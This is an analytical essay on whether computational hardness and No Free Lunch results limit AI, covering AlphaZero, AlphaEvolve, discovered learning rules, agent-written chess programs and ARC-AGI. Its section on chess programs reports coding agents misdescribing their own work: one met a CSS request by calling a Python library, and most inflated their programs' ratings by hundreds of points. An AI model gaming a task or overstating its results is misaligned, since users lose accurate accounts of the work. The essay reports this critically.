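For the first two types, he separates claims that a limit exists from claims that one may exist, because only the first kind requires a proof. Fodor's argument is of the second kind. The frame problem is roughly that of working out what changes and what stays the same when something happens. Solving it exactly is intractable in general, but Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so a machine might not need to either.

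Many of the arguments are about learnability, even when stated in stronger terms. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models lack a model of how the world works. A large enough network could probably represent such a model, so the open question is whether it could learn one from text, which is partly a matter for experiment. In 2020 Bender and Koller predicted that no system trained only on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, a language model released that year, could do simple sums like this one.

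Guerzhoy also points out that evolution is a physical process and that it produced people. He says that anyone who thinks producing a human-level user of language is intractable for every physical process must therefore either accept that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or, as he would, doubt the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm.

But critics have an easier response, which follows from his own reply to van Rooij and colleagues. A problem can be intractable in general even if the case that evolution faced was not hard. Critics could also accept that the unlikely event happened, since the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe would hide how unlikely it was. Evolution therefore makes a universal claim of intractability less plausible without refuting it.

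### Why hardness results need not limit AI

Other critics use complexity theory without claiming a proof about learning. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that AI could not improve itself explosively because the difficulty of designing an intelligence probably grows faster than the level of intelligence aimed for. If the difficulty grows with the square of that level, a system twice as capable as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as the team, which is about 70 per cent as capable as the system itself.

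In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist known as Gwern replies to Naam and to a broader argument, according to which most useful tasks belong to hard classes, so even a very intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can. He lists several ways in which programs get round hardness results in practice:

- **Typical cases.** The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. It is NP-hard, but programs have found the best route through as many as 85,900 cities. Brute force would have had to compare a number of routes with more than 386,000 digits.
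- **Approximation.** By 2007 a program had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one.
- **Randomness.** Some algorithms are faster if they may occasionally give a wrong answer, and running them several times makes a mistake very unlikely.
- **Specialisation.** A method that sorts only whole numbers can be faster than one that has to sort anything.
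- **Changing the problem.** A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow barcodes on the floor.

Hardness results also leave out constant factors, so two systems can face the same exponential growth and still differ greatly in what they can do. Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, if their rules of thumb were better than people's imperfect ones. A machine could also use more computers, although this helps little under exponential growth.

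Some of these replies don't work against the Ingenia theorem. The theorem already allows random choices and requires results only slightly better than chance, so neither randomness nor approximation avoids it. Specialisation does, because a method for learning human behaviour doesn't have to learn everything else. The limited complexity of real situations may also help, since the theorem concerns growth without limit.

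Similarly, none of this shows that a particular hard problem has a shortcut. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory offers no practical insight into the limits of AI. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues instead that computational hardness is a better basis than "intelligence" for judging what AI can do. This is reasonable where people have evidence about the cases that matter. Factoring is the best example, because much of the encryption on the internet relies on large numbers that anyone can generate but nobody knows how to factor.

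A more intelligent machine might be no better than people at factoring those numbers on the same computers, but it might still read the messages. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency often gets past encryption by stealing keys, exploiting faulty software or tampering with computers in the post. Whether a machine can read a message therefore depends on every way of getting at the text, not only on how hard factoring is.

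## The reply that general intelligence finds the procedures itself

Defenders of existence arguments say that general intelligence is the ability to find a way of doing a task, as the National Security Agency's staff did with encrypted messages, so critics who demand an algorithm for every task are asking for the wrong thing. Their reply has four steps:

1. A general intelligence is a system that finds workable procedures for many kinds of task that nobody specified in advance.
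2. People are such systems, at least to some degree.
3. Such a system finds the procedure for a new task itself, so its builder does not have to supply one.
4. The builder therefore needs only one procedure, the one that finds the others.

Parents do not have to know any chemistry to raise a future chemist, because the child will be able to learn it. On this view, the builder of a generally intelligent machine does not have to answer a critic who asks how it would design a new drug, because the machine will be able to work that out itself.

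If the reply is right, the builder needs only one procedure, the general intelligence that finds the others. But the reply does not show that anyone can find that procedure or has the resources to run it.

### Three accounts of general intelligence

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon gave an early account of how a system might find procedures itself. They proposed that machines and people solve problems by heuristic search, generating possible solutions step by step and using information about the problem to decide where to look next. To solve 9x + 4 = 2x + 7,004, for example, a program could try x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, succeeding on the 1,001st attempt. A better program would subtract 2x and 4 from both sides, because that brings the equation closer to the form "x = some number". This gives 7x = 7,000, and dividing by 7 gives x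 = 1,000.

In the late 1950s, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built a program to find procedures, the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal and searched for an operation that would reduce the difference. The same code could solve puzzles and prove theorems in logic. But people had to describe each problem in symbols, list the permitted operations and specify which operation reduced which difference, so they had done much of the work of finding a procedure before the program started.

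In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that does not depend on how a system works. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as

score(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Suppose there were only two environments, the first with a K of 3 bits and the second with a K of 5. A specialist that collected full reward in the second and no reward in the first would score 1/32, or about 0.03. A generalist that collected half the reward in each would score 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.08.

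This definition is exact, but it gives the reply little support. It does not account for computing time, so AIXI, which no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. It also gives almost no weight to any single complicated environment. If the shortest program for a world containing a chess opponent were 800 bits long, that world would add less than 10⁻²⁴⁰ to the score.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, not the level of skill it has reached. Developers can raise a program's skill at any one task by giving it more training data or more built-in knowledge, such as chess endgame tables. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after playing it 50 times and the other after 50 million, Chollet would count the first as more intelligent.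 This definition is closer to what the reply needs, although a builder would also have to count computing time, which Chollet's formal measure leaves out.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generality, according to Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). A system may cope with variations of one task, with surprises across a family of related tasks, or with anything in the range of human experience. Chollet uses "generality" for the last of these, though he accepts that it is general only in a limited sense. By contrast, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which Hutter co-wrote, defines general intelligence as "the ability to solve arbitrary solvable problems". No person meets that standard, so step 2 of the reply is plausible only on a weaker definition such as Chollet's.

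*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that some AI methods are much more general than others. It contrasts Deep Blue, which could not even play checkers, with the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo, which also produced record-breaking chess and excellent play at Atari video games. But it concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality. Without one, nobody can calculate how much more general a program would have to be to match a person.

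### The finder needs an algorithm too

Finding procedures is itself a task, so a critic can demand an algorithm for that too. The website Conversational Leadership quotes the writer Erik Larson's claim that "No algorithm exists for general intelligence." If Larson means that nobody has written one down, he has a good reason to doubt predictions that rely on having one. The stronger claim that none exists needs a separate argument, because anyone who thinks that brains compute must accept that there is such an algorithm.

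A 2014 post on LessWrong, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, explains why the second demand may be as hard to meet as the first. A machine might become general by writing a special program for each task it meets. But to write a suitable program, it would have to understand the task, which might already require general intelligence.

This is a serious problem only if a finder has to be as sophisticated as the procedures it finds. A comment under the post mentions a very simple finder, the weighted majority algorithm, which learns which of many predictors to trust:

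1. Give each of N predictors a weight of 1.
2. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, go with the side that has more weight.
3. After the answer is known, halve the weight of every predictor that was wrong.

A short proof limits the number of mistakes. Whenever the combined prediction is wrong, predictors with at least half of the total weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, all the predictors together weigh at most N × (3/4)ᴹ. If the best predictor has made m mistakes, it still weighs (1/2)ᵐ, which cannot be more than the total. Rearranging gives

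M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂N).

If the best of 1,000 predictors makes 10 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 48, and with a million predictors it makes at most 72. The algorithm needs no knowledge of the subject, and these limits hold whatever the questions are.

However, someone has to supply the predictors and run them. If the predictors were all the 100-bit programs, the limit would still be only 265 mistakes, but each prediction would require running about 10³⁰ programs. Another difficulty, raised in the discussion under the post, is that the algorithm combines predictions about one question, while real tasks involve several. Someone planning an expedition like Columbus's has to divide time between raising money at court, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and separate predictors for each do not determine how much time each should get.

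Gradient descent is a more impressive example, because its rule fits in a few lines and it has found network weights that no programmer could have written by hand. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects that in such cases people structure the problem, choose the architecture and provide the training data, which leaves the machine only simple computations. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and concludes that neither current models nor any foreseeable ones of this type can achieve general intelligence.

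Roitblat is right that an account of who found a procedure should include this help. But people built the architecture and collected the data once for a very wide range of tasks, and step 3 requires only that they did not have to write a separate procedure for each. To support his conclusion about foreseeable models, Roitblat also needs a reason to think that machines cannot take over more of the work.

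Some defenders answer the demand for an algorithm differently. They argue that if a system changes its own programming, no one can judge it by its current program. An ordinary computer repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and goes on to the next. Studying this cycle reveals almost nothing about which problems the computer will solve, because it can load new programs from anywhere. Similarly, a mind may later acquire a procedure it lacks now.

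This comparison shows that a system's present abilities do not limit its future ones. But people write the programs that a computer's fetch-and-execute cycle runs, so being able to run any procedure does not mean being able to find a good one. A program that rewrites itself still starts from a first version, and a critic can ask why its changes would be improvements.

In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao thinks people often hide this step behind the word "general". He compares them to someone who believes that building better and better aeroplanes will eventually produce a time machine. The usual answer is that general intelligence, unlike a time machine, already exists in people. Rao rejects this answer because he does not think people are general intelligences.

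Replacing many problems with one may also make the remaining problem harder. A commenter under *The Futility of Intelligence* compares general intelligence to NP-complete problems. Proving that a new problem is NP-complete shows that it is hard too, but doesn't provide a fast way to solve the old ones. The commenter says researchers have claimed in turn that logic, rules of thumb, a huge store of common sense and good compression would produce general intelligence, and now treats every such claim as evidence that the new problem is as hard as the old one.

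In reply, another commenter pointed to people as proof that this problem has a solution. The comparison is also less discouraging than it seems, because translating many problems into a single hard one can still be useful. Engineers translate scheduling and chip-design problems into the satisfiability problem (SAT) so that one good SAT program can work on all of them, although it can be hopelessly slow in the worst case. Text prediction has been useful in a similar way, because improving it also improved translation and summarising.

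### Whether "intelligence" explains anything

Even if a builder has a system that finds the procedures, calling it intelligent does not explain how it finds them. *The Futility of Intelligence* suggests replacing the word "intelligence" with "magic". One of its examples is the claim that superhuman intelligence could use the internet to expand its computing power. According to the post, the claim conveys just as much after the replacement, and someone who attributes an AI's advantage to intelligence can make no new predictions.

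Commenters disagreed. One compared "intelligent" to "fast". Saying that a cheetah will win a race because it is fast does not describe its muscles, but it does rule out other explanations, such as a head start. Another compared "intelligent" to "iron ore" before modern chemistry, when people could define the ore only as rock of a certain appearance from which a certain process produced iron. That definition did not explain why the process worked, but it helped them decide which rocks to dig up.

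The comparison with speed works because people can time a cheetah before the race. If the only evidence of a general's intelligence is the battles he won, saying that he won them because he was intelligent explains nothing. The commenters discuss a general who has won four evenly matched battles in a row. One average general in 16 would do this by luck. If he was equally likely beforehand to be an average general or a genius who always wins, the four wins make it about 94 per cent likely that he is a genius. But if only one general in 100 is such a genius, the probability is 14 per cent, and it takes ten wins in a row to raise it to 91 per cent.

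Winning ten battles would still be evidence only about battles. The word "general" adds the prediction that a system which has learned several unrelated tasks well will also do well at the next one. People can test that prediction, so the concept has content. But it does not help anyone build a system that finds procedures, because it describes what the system achieves and leaves out the method. General intelligence is what the builder has to produce, so a defender who uses it as the reason to expect success is arguing in a circle.

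### Why no learner wins on average

Some people deny that a general finder of procedures could exist. They say an algorithm behaves intelligently only in the domains it was designed for. Their best support comes from the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s.

Three points in a row, each labelled 0 or 1, are enough to show how these theorems work. A learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. The table compares a learner that copies the second label with one that predicts its opposite, over all eight possible labellings.

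| Labels of the three points | Copying learner | Contrary learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four cases out of eight, and no other learner can do better. Whatever the first two labels are, exactly two of the eight labellings fit them, and those two disagree about the third point, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. The same reasoning applies to any number of points, so averaged over all possible labellings, every learner does no better than a coin toss on the points it has not seen.

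An AI could not avoid the theorems by choosing among many algorithms, although Yampolskiy suggests it could, because the choice is part of its procedure. For example, a learner that copies the second label when the first two agree, and predicts its opposite when they differ, is still right in four cases out of eight.

The theorems do depend on counting every labelling equally. Without the two labellings in which the label changes twice (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1), the copying learner is right in four cases out of six and the contrary learner in only two. The difference grows with the number of points. A row of 100 points has about 10³⁰ possible labellings, but the label changes at most once in only 200 of them. If the true labelling is one of those 200, a copying learner that has seen the first 99 labels will predict the last one correctly in 198 cases out of 200.

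So the important question is whether our world resembles the average over all labellings. If it did, the ground would be as likely to give way at the next step as to hold, no matter how long it had held before. Chollet, quoted by Yampolskiy, says that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so its tasks are not spread evenly over all possible problems. Hutter says in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*, that simple, computable theories describe virtually everything in the universe. *General intelligence test*, another online discussion, adds that the theorems matter only for environments so perverse that a program that breeds from its worst candidates can beat one that breeds from its best.

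File compression is a useful comparison. No program can shorten every file without losing information, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Any given program can shorten fewer than one in 500 files of a given length by ten bits or more. Yet ordinary compression programs often reduce a text to less than half its length, because texts are far from random.

The theorems therefore allow for a finder that works well across most of the tasks people meet. They show that it must make assumptions about the world, but not how specific those assumptions have to be. "The world follows short programs" is a very broad assumption, but a learner that relies on it alone, like AIXItl, is far too slow. Narrower assumptions make learning faster but somewhat less general, and nobody knows how general a learner can be and still run fast enough to use.

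### Whether people are general enough

LeCun, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says artificial general intelligence is a misnomer because even human intelligence is very specialised. He imagines cutting a person's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles its million fibres in a fixed, random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but he is sure the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the device were inserted in infancy. The brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. The number of possible orders has more than five million digits, and almost none of them would preserve that arrangement.

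Chollet adds that people cannot think effectively in four dimensions. They are also much worse at finding the longest route through a set of cities than the shortest, and do worse at it than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited city.

These examples are about what a brain can do unaided, but the reply is about finding procedures. A person who cannot do a task directly may still be able to find a procedure that uses tools. People thought of the farthest-city rule and can follow it with a map and a ruler. They could also largely undo LeCun's shuffle with a program that measures which fibres tend to be active together, since neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike.

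But this defence also shifts the task of finding procedures from one person to a whole society. Most people who use a map, a computer or algebra learned how from others, and these methods took many generations to develop. One person alone would rediscover very few of them. If the example of a general intelligence that finds procedures is a society with its libraries and laboratories, a machine equal to one person might not find the procedures it needs.

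Another version of the objection is that the mind is a bundle of special skills. Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* describes two research traditions that developed separately. Evolutionary psychologists have found evidence of mental mechanisms for particular kinds of content, such as sex or social status. Intelligence researchers have found as much evidence for a general factor, meaning that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that this factor shows only that human abilities are correlated, not that people would be good at every kind of task.

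If the skills were all inborn, a builder might have to supply each one, and step 4 would fail. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts that view, which it calls "evolved modularity", with the hypothesis that one general learning algorithm produces most of the brain's abilities. The two views can be partly reconciled. A comment in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* accepts that adult brains contain many specialised modules but argues that these develop through a general learning system. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes general intelligence as a system of interdependent specialised processes. On his account, the builder needs more than one component, but far fewer than there are tasks.

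The strongest evidence for some general ability is that people do many things for which evolution cannot have prepared them, such as chemical engineering and computer programming. Commenters under *The Futility of Intelligence* compare people with dogs. People would win at chess, cooking and submarine warfare, though they did not evolve a separate module for submarines.

A general finder could still be a bad investment. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagines machines with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. It takes a machine's power to be the product of the three scores and supposes that the following designs are equally hard to build:

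| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised machine is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. The numbers are invented, so they show only that a more general machine might not be more powerful. The post's main evidence is that, up to 2014, researchers had made great progress on narrow tasks and little on general ones, and programs had mastered chess without any broader understanding. This was a reason for doubt at the time, but AlphaGo's successors soon provided a counterexample by beating the best specialised chess programs with a more general method.

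### Tasks with no efficient procedure

Even a generally intelligent system cannot find an efficient procedure for a task that has none, and some tasks may have none. *General intelligence* describes a possible example that anyone could set. It uses a hash function, which turns any string of bits into a scrambled code. The code is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Someone picks a long random string, publishes its code and asks for the string. If the string has 256 bits, there are about 10⁷⁷ candidates, and a trillion computers each checking a billion a second would need about 4 × 10⁴⁸ years to try them all. The setter knows the answer, but unless the hash function has a weakness, no intelligence that fits in the universe could work it out from the code alone.

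*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that people are poor general intelligences because they do badly at a similar task, predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen program will do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do that either. Failing at such tasks therefore does not show that people or machines are less general than they could be.

The objection matters only for tasks that nobody has done, because people already use feasible procedures for the others. When someone predicts that a general intelligence will cure ageing or make a room-temperature superconductor, the reply explains what would do the searching. It does not show that such a cure or material exists, or that a search with realistic experiments would find it.

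There may also be tasks where people are already close to the best possible performance. Another commenter under *The Futility of Intelligence* points out that a person who could look up a complete solution to checkers would draw against any opponent, however intelligent. The commenter wonders whether dealing with the world is similar, with most of the benefit coming from a finite list of fairly ordinary skills. This is a guess, and it seems a poor fit for fields such as mathematics, where each solved problem suggests new ones. But where it is true, a machine that was better at finding procedures would find little that improved on what people already do.

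### One claim instead of many

The reply can make a prediction based on the existence argument more probable. Suppose someone predicts that a machine will do 50 different jobs, and the prediction depends on people finding a workable procedure for each job separately. If each procedure has a 90 per cent chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance that people find all 50 is only about half a per cent. With the reply, the prediction depends only on whether people can build and afford a finder good enough for all 50 jobs. Someone who gives that a 30 per cent chance can give the prediction the same chance.

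But the reply gives no reason to choose 30 per cent over 3 or 90. The claim that a machine can find the procedures itself is also more ambitious than any of the 50 claims it replaces, and if it is false, the prediction loses its support for every job. People are evidence that something can find procedures for itself, but whether a particular machine can do so depends on how well it does tasks its developers did not prepare it for, and on how much data, computing time and human help it needs.

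*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that a machine may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, so failing at an apparently obvious task does not by itself show that it lacks general intelligence. For the same reason, a brilliant result in one field does not show that a machine has general intelligence.

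## What AI systems have found by themselves

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one method and beat the best existing program at each. Its developers supplied the rules of each game, a neural network, a way of searching ahead and a rule for adjusting the network's weights, but no opening moves, piece values or records of human games.

For any position, the network estimates who will win and gives each legal move a probability. AlphaZero starts with random weights and improves by repeating four steps:

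1. It plays a game against itself. At each turn it looks ahead along the lines that the network rates as most promising, which usually leads to a better move than the network alone would choose.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine who won.
3. Training moves the network's estimates closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the choices that the search made.
4. The next game uses the improved network.

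The learned estimate replaces the evaluation function that Shannon had to take from chess books, and it lets the program search far fewer positions. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, examined 70 million. In 100 games AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. Critics thought the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a later match of 1,000 games by 155 wins to 6.

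The same method worked in Go, where programs built on Shannon's plan had stayed weak. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first to show that a game-playing program could be both general and strong.

To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in about nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and AlphaZero does poorly by that definition. It also had to train separately for each game, and it needed exact rules so that it could play millions of games and determine the winner of each.

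### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

AlphaZero searched for good moves, but its successor AlphaEvolve searches for programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labour in which people define what counts as a good solution and the system works out how to get one. The user writes an evaluator that gives each program one or more scores. The user also provides a first program that works, however badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The system then repeats this loop:

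1. Choose a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Write a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. Have a language model suggest changes to the chosen program.
4. Apply the changes to make a new program.
5. Run the evaluator on it.
6. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

The database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that becomes useful later. AlphaEvolve used two versions of Google's Gemini, a fast one that made many suggestions and a slower one that made fewer but better ones.

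Like Levin's search, AlphaEvolve generates programs and checks the results. It does not have to try every program, because a language model trained on human-written code generates promising ones. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used smaller models and needed millions of candidate programs. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing time evaluating each one.

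AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 if the calculation may use complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. A large matrix can be divided into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, and each block can be divided the same way, so the saving repeats at every level.

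| Method | Multiplications, 4 by 4 | Multiplications, 4,096 by 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | 69 billion |
| Strassen | 49 | 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 12.2 billion |

Brute force could not have found this method. Each of the 48 multiplications has 48 weights, which determine how it combines the entries of the two matrices and where its result goes. That makes 2,304 weights. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁰⁹⁹ candidates. A program can easily check one candidate by expanding the products and comparing them exactly with the right answer.

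People gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for these numbers by gradient descent, and AlphaEvolve improved it through 15 changes. Some added random noise to help the program explore, and others pushed the numbers towards whole or half values. The improved program then found the 48-multiplication method. AlphaEvolve had therefore produced a better finder, as step 3 of the defenders' reply requires, though it started from one that people had supplied.

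The practical gain is smaller than the publicity suggested. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, although they could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's version is no practical help for matrices of real numbers, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. On a simple count, it would use fewer multiplications than Strassen's method only for matrices with more than 10³² rows. Other researchers published a version without complex numbers the following month.

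Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. Most of them involve finding an object that is as large, small or dense as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75 per cent of the problems and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Some improvements were tiny. For example, the best known bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

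Other researchers have since reproduced this kind of result with models that anyone can download. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system built on the same idea and reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Its developers had the advantage of knowing that such scores were possible.

### A learning rule that people did not write

AlphaZero's developers wrote the rule that adjusted its weights, and AlphaEvolve's first program for matrix multiplication used gradient descent. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a machine found a learning rule itself. Human designers had usually based such rules on a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current situation. In 2020, according to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning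 Algorithms*, nobody knew whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic concepts like the value function.

The system consists of two learning processes, one inside the other:

1. Many agents play games. Besides choosing actions, each agent makes a set of predictions whose meaning nobody has specified.
2. A separate network serves as the learning rule. It receives the agents' actions, predictions and rewards, and it sets targets for their future actions and predictions.
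3. Each agent adjusts its weights to get closer to those targets.
4. After several rounds, an outer procedure adjusts the rule network so that agents trained by it earn more reward.

One version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari video games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports a score of 13.86 for it, higher than that of any previous hand-designed rule. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human tester. The figure averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate it.

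The rule also worked in sets of games that had played no part in its discovery, including the dungeon game NetHack, so it was not specific to Atari. Another version, Disco103, was trained on a wider range of games and did better still. Oh and colleagues found that the unspecified predictions had come to anticipate important events, such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices would be.

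People still supplied the games, their scoring systems, the networks and the outer procedure. The result is evidence that a machine can improve on one of the most important parts that people used to design, but the machine still needs a procedure to start from.

Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to search for learning algorithms for games with hidden information. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, the algorithms it found did better than the best existing ones. AlphaEvolve's output is code, which people can read and check more easily than a network's weights.

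### Chess programs written by language models

Chess tests the defenders' reply more directly, because it is the standard example critics use when they demand an algorithm for a task. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are language models that can write, run and test programs. If the reply is right, someone should be able to ask one of these agents for a chess program without explaining how to write it.

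*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes 34 chess programs that these two agents wrote in 17 programming languages. Acher installed missing tools, reported errors and sometimes told the agents to improve a program's rating, but he gave them no advice about chess or algorithms. The agents produced at least one working program in every language, including Brainfuck, which has only eight instructions and no direct way to look up the contents of a given square.

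Acher and Jézéquel then measured most of the programs against opponents of known strength on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher should score about three-quarters of the available points. The table gives a selection of the results, using one price for all input text and another for all output text to make the agents comparable.

| Language | Measured rating | Agent's own estimate | Prompts | Cost |
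|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 2,096 | 2,212 | 3 | $2 |
| Rust | 1,989 | 1,879 | 55 | $103 |
| C++ | 1,709 | 2,087 | 16 | $114 |
| x86-64 assembly | 1,403 | 2,481 | 12 | $66 |
| COBOL | 1,365 | 1,600–1,700 | 24 | $474 |
| APL | 686 | 1,040 | 26 | $156 |

The best program plays like a strong club player. The $2 cost figure is probably too low, since the log records only about 14,000 output tokens for nearly 4,900 lines of code, but even $100 would be very little for a working chess program.

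Language models can write chess programs that play much better than the models do themselves. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) measured the rating of OpenAI's model o3 at about 758. The gap of more than 1,300 points between the program and o3 is approximate because the models and rating methods differ. Newer models still play at the level of a novice or casual player.

Models sometimes write a program to do a task without being asked to. In *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600*, a user describes playing ChatGPT against weakened versions of Stockfish. When the user asked how it chose its moves, ChatGPT said it had written a Python program to play for it.

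It is unclear whether the agents found their procedures or remembered them. Their programs rely on minimax, alpha-beta pruning and other techniques that have been in the literature for decades. Acher and Jézéquel examined 26 versions of the component that follows captures until the position becomes quiet, as Shannon had proposed, and all had the same basic structure. Eleven also included a shortcut with a threshold between 900 and 950 hundredths of a pawn, as in an article on the Chess Programming Wiki. The code was new, however, and an audit found no recognisable copies of existing chess programs.

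The agents supplied the algorithm, as a general intelligence should according to the reply, but people had already discovered and published it. An agent that can do this is useful to someone who wants a chess program in COBOL, but the result is much weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody has published a method.

The study also found problems with how the agents judged their own work. When asked for a chess program in CSS, a language for styling web pages, Codex at first wrote one that used an existing Python chess library for the rules and CSS only to draw the board. Most agents also overestimated their programs' ratings by hundreds of points. The estimate for the assembly program was 1,078 points too high, a gap at which the weaker player would score about one point in 500 games.

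Much of the error came from testing with too few games, played too fast. If draws are ignored, the formula Acher and Jézéquel use gives a standard error of about 78 points for 20 games between equal players, and 3.5 points for 10,000 games. Twenty games after each change are therefore too few to show whether a ten-point improvement is real. In the forum discussion *GeminiChess, an LLM built engine*, smatovic (2025) estimated that an AI would need about 10,000 games to confirm a gain of ten points and 100,000 to confirm a gain of one. As a program gets better, the remaining improvements get smaller and take more games to confirm.

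### Brute force and efficient learning in ARC-AGI

Chollet designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to measure how well a system copes with tasks it has not seen before. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid.

Brute force did better on these puzzles than Chollet had intended. The program that won a public competition in 2020 tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating or cropping a grid, until one fitted all the examples. It solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks, and all the entries together solved about half. Such programs can find only short solutions. With 140 operations, there are about 400 million sequences of four, but 3 × 10²¹ sequences of ten.

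ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026, makes brute force much less rewarding. It consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system that finds the solution after thousands of random moves gets very little credit. ARC Prize also publishes what each run costs, and its *Leaderboard* page describes efficiency as part of intelligence.

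People can solve all of these games. The best score by a leading AI model when the test came out was 0.50 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions:

| Model | Software around the model | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | standard | 0.50% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% | not given |
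| GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The second column lists the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model and controls what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

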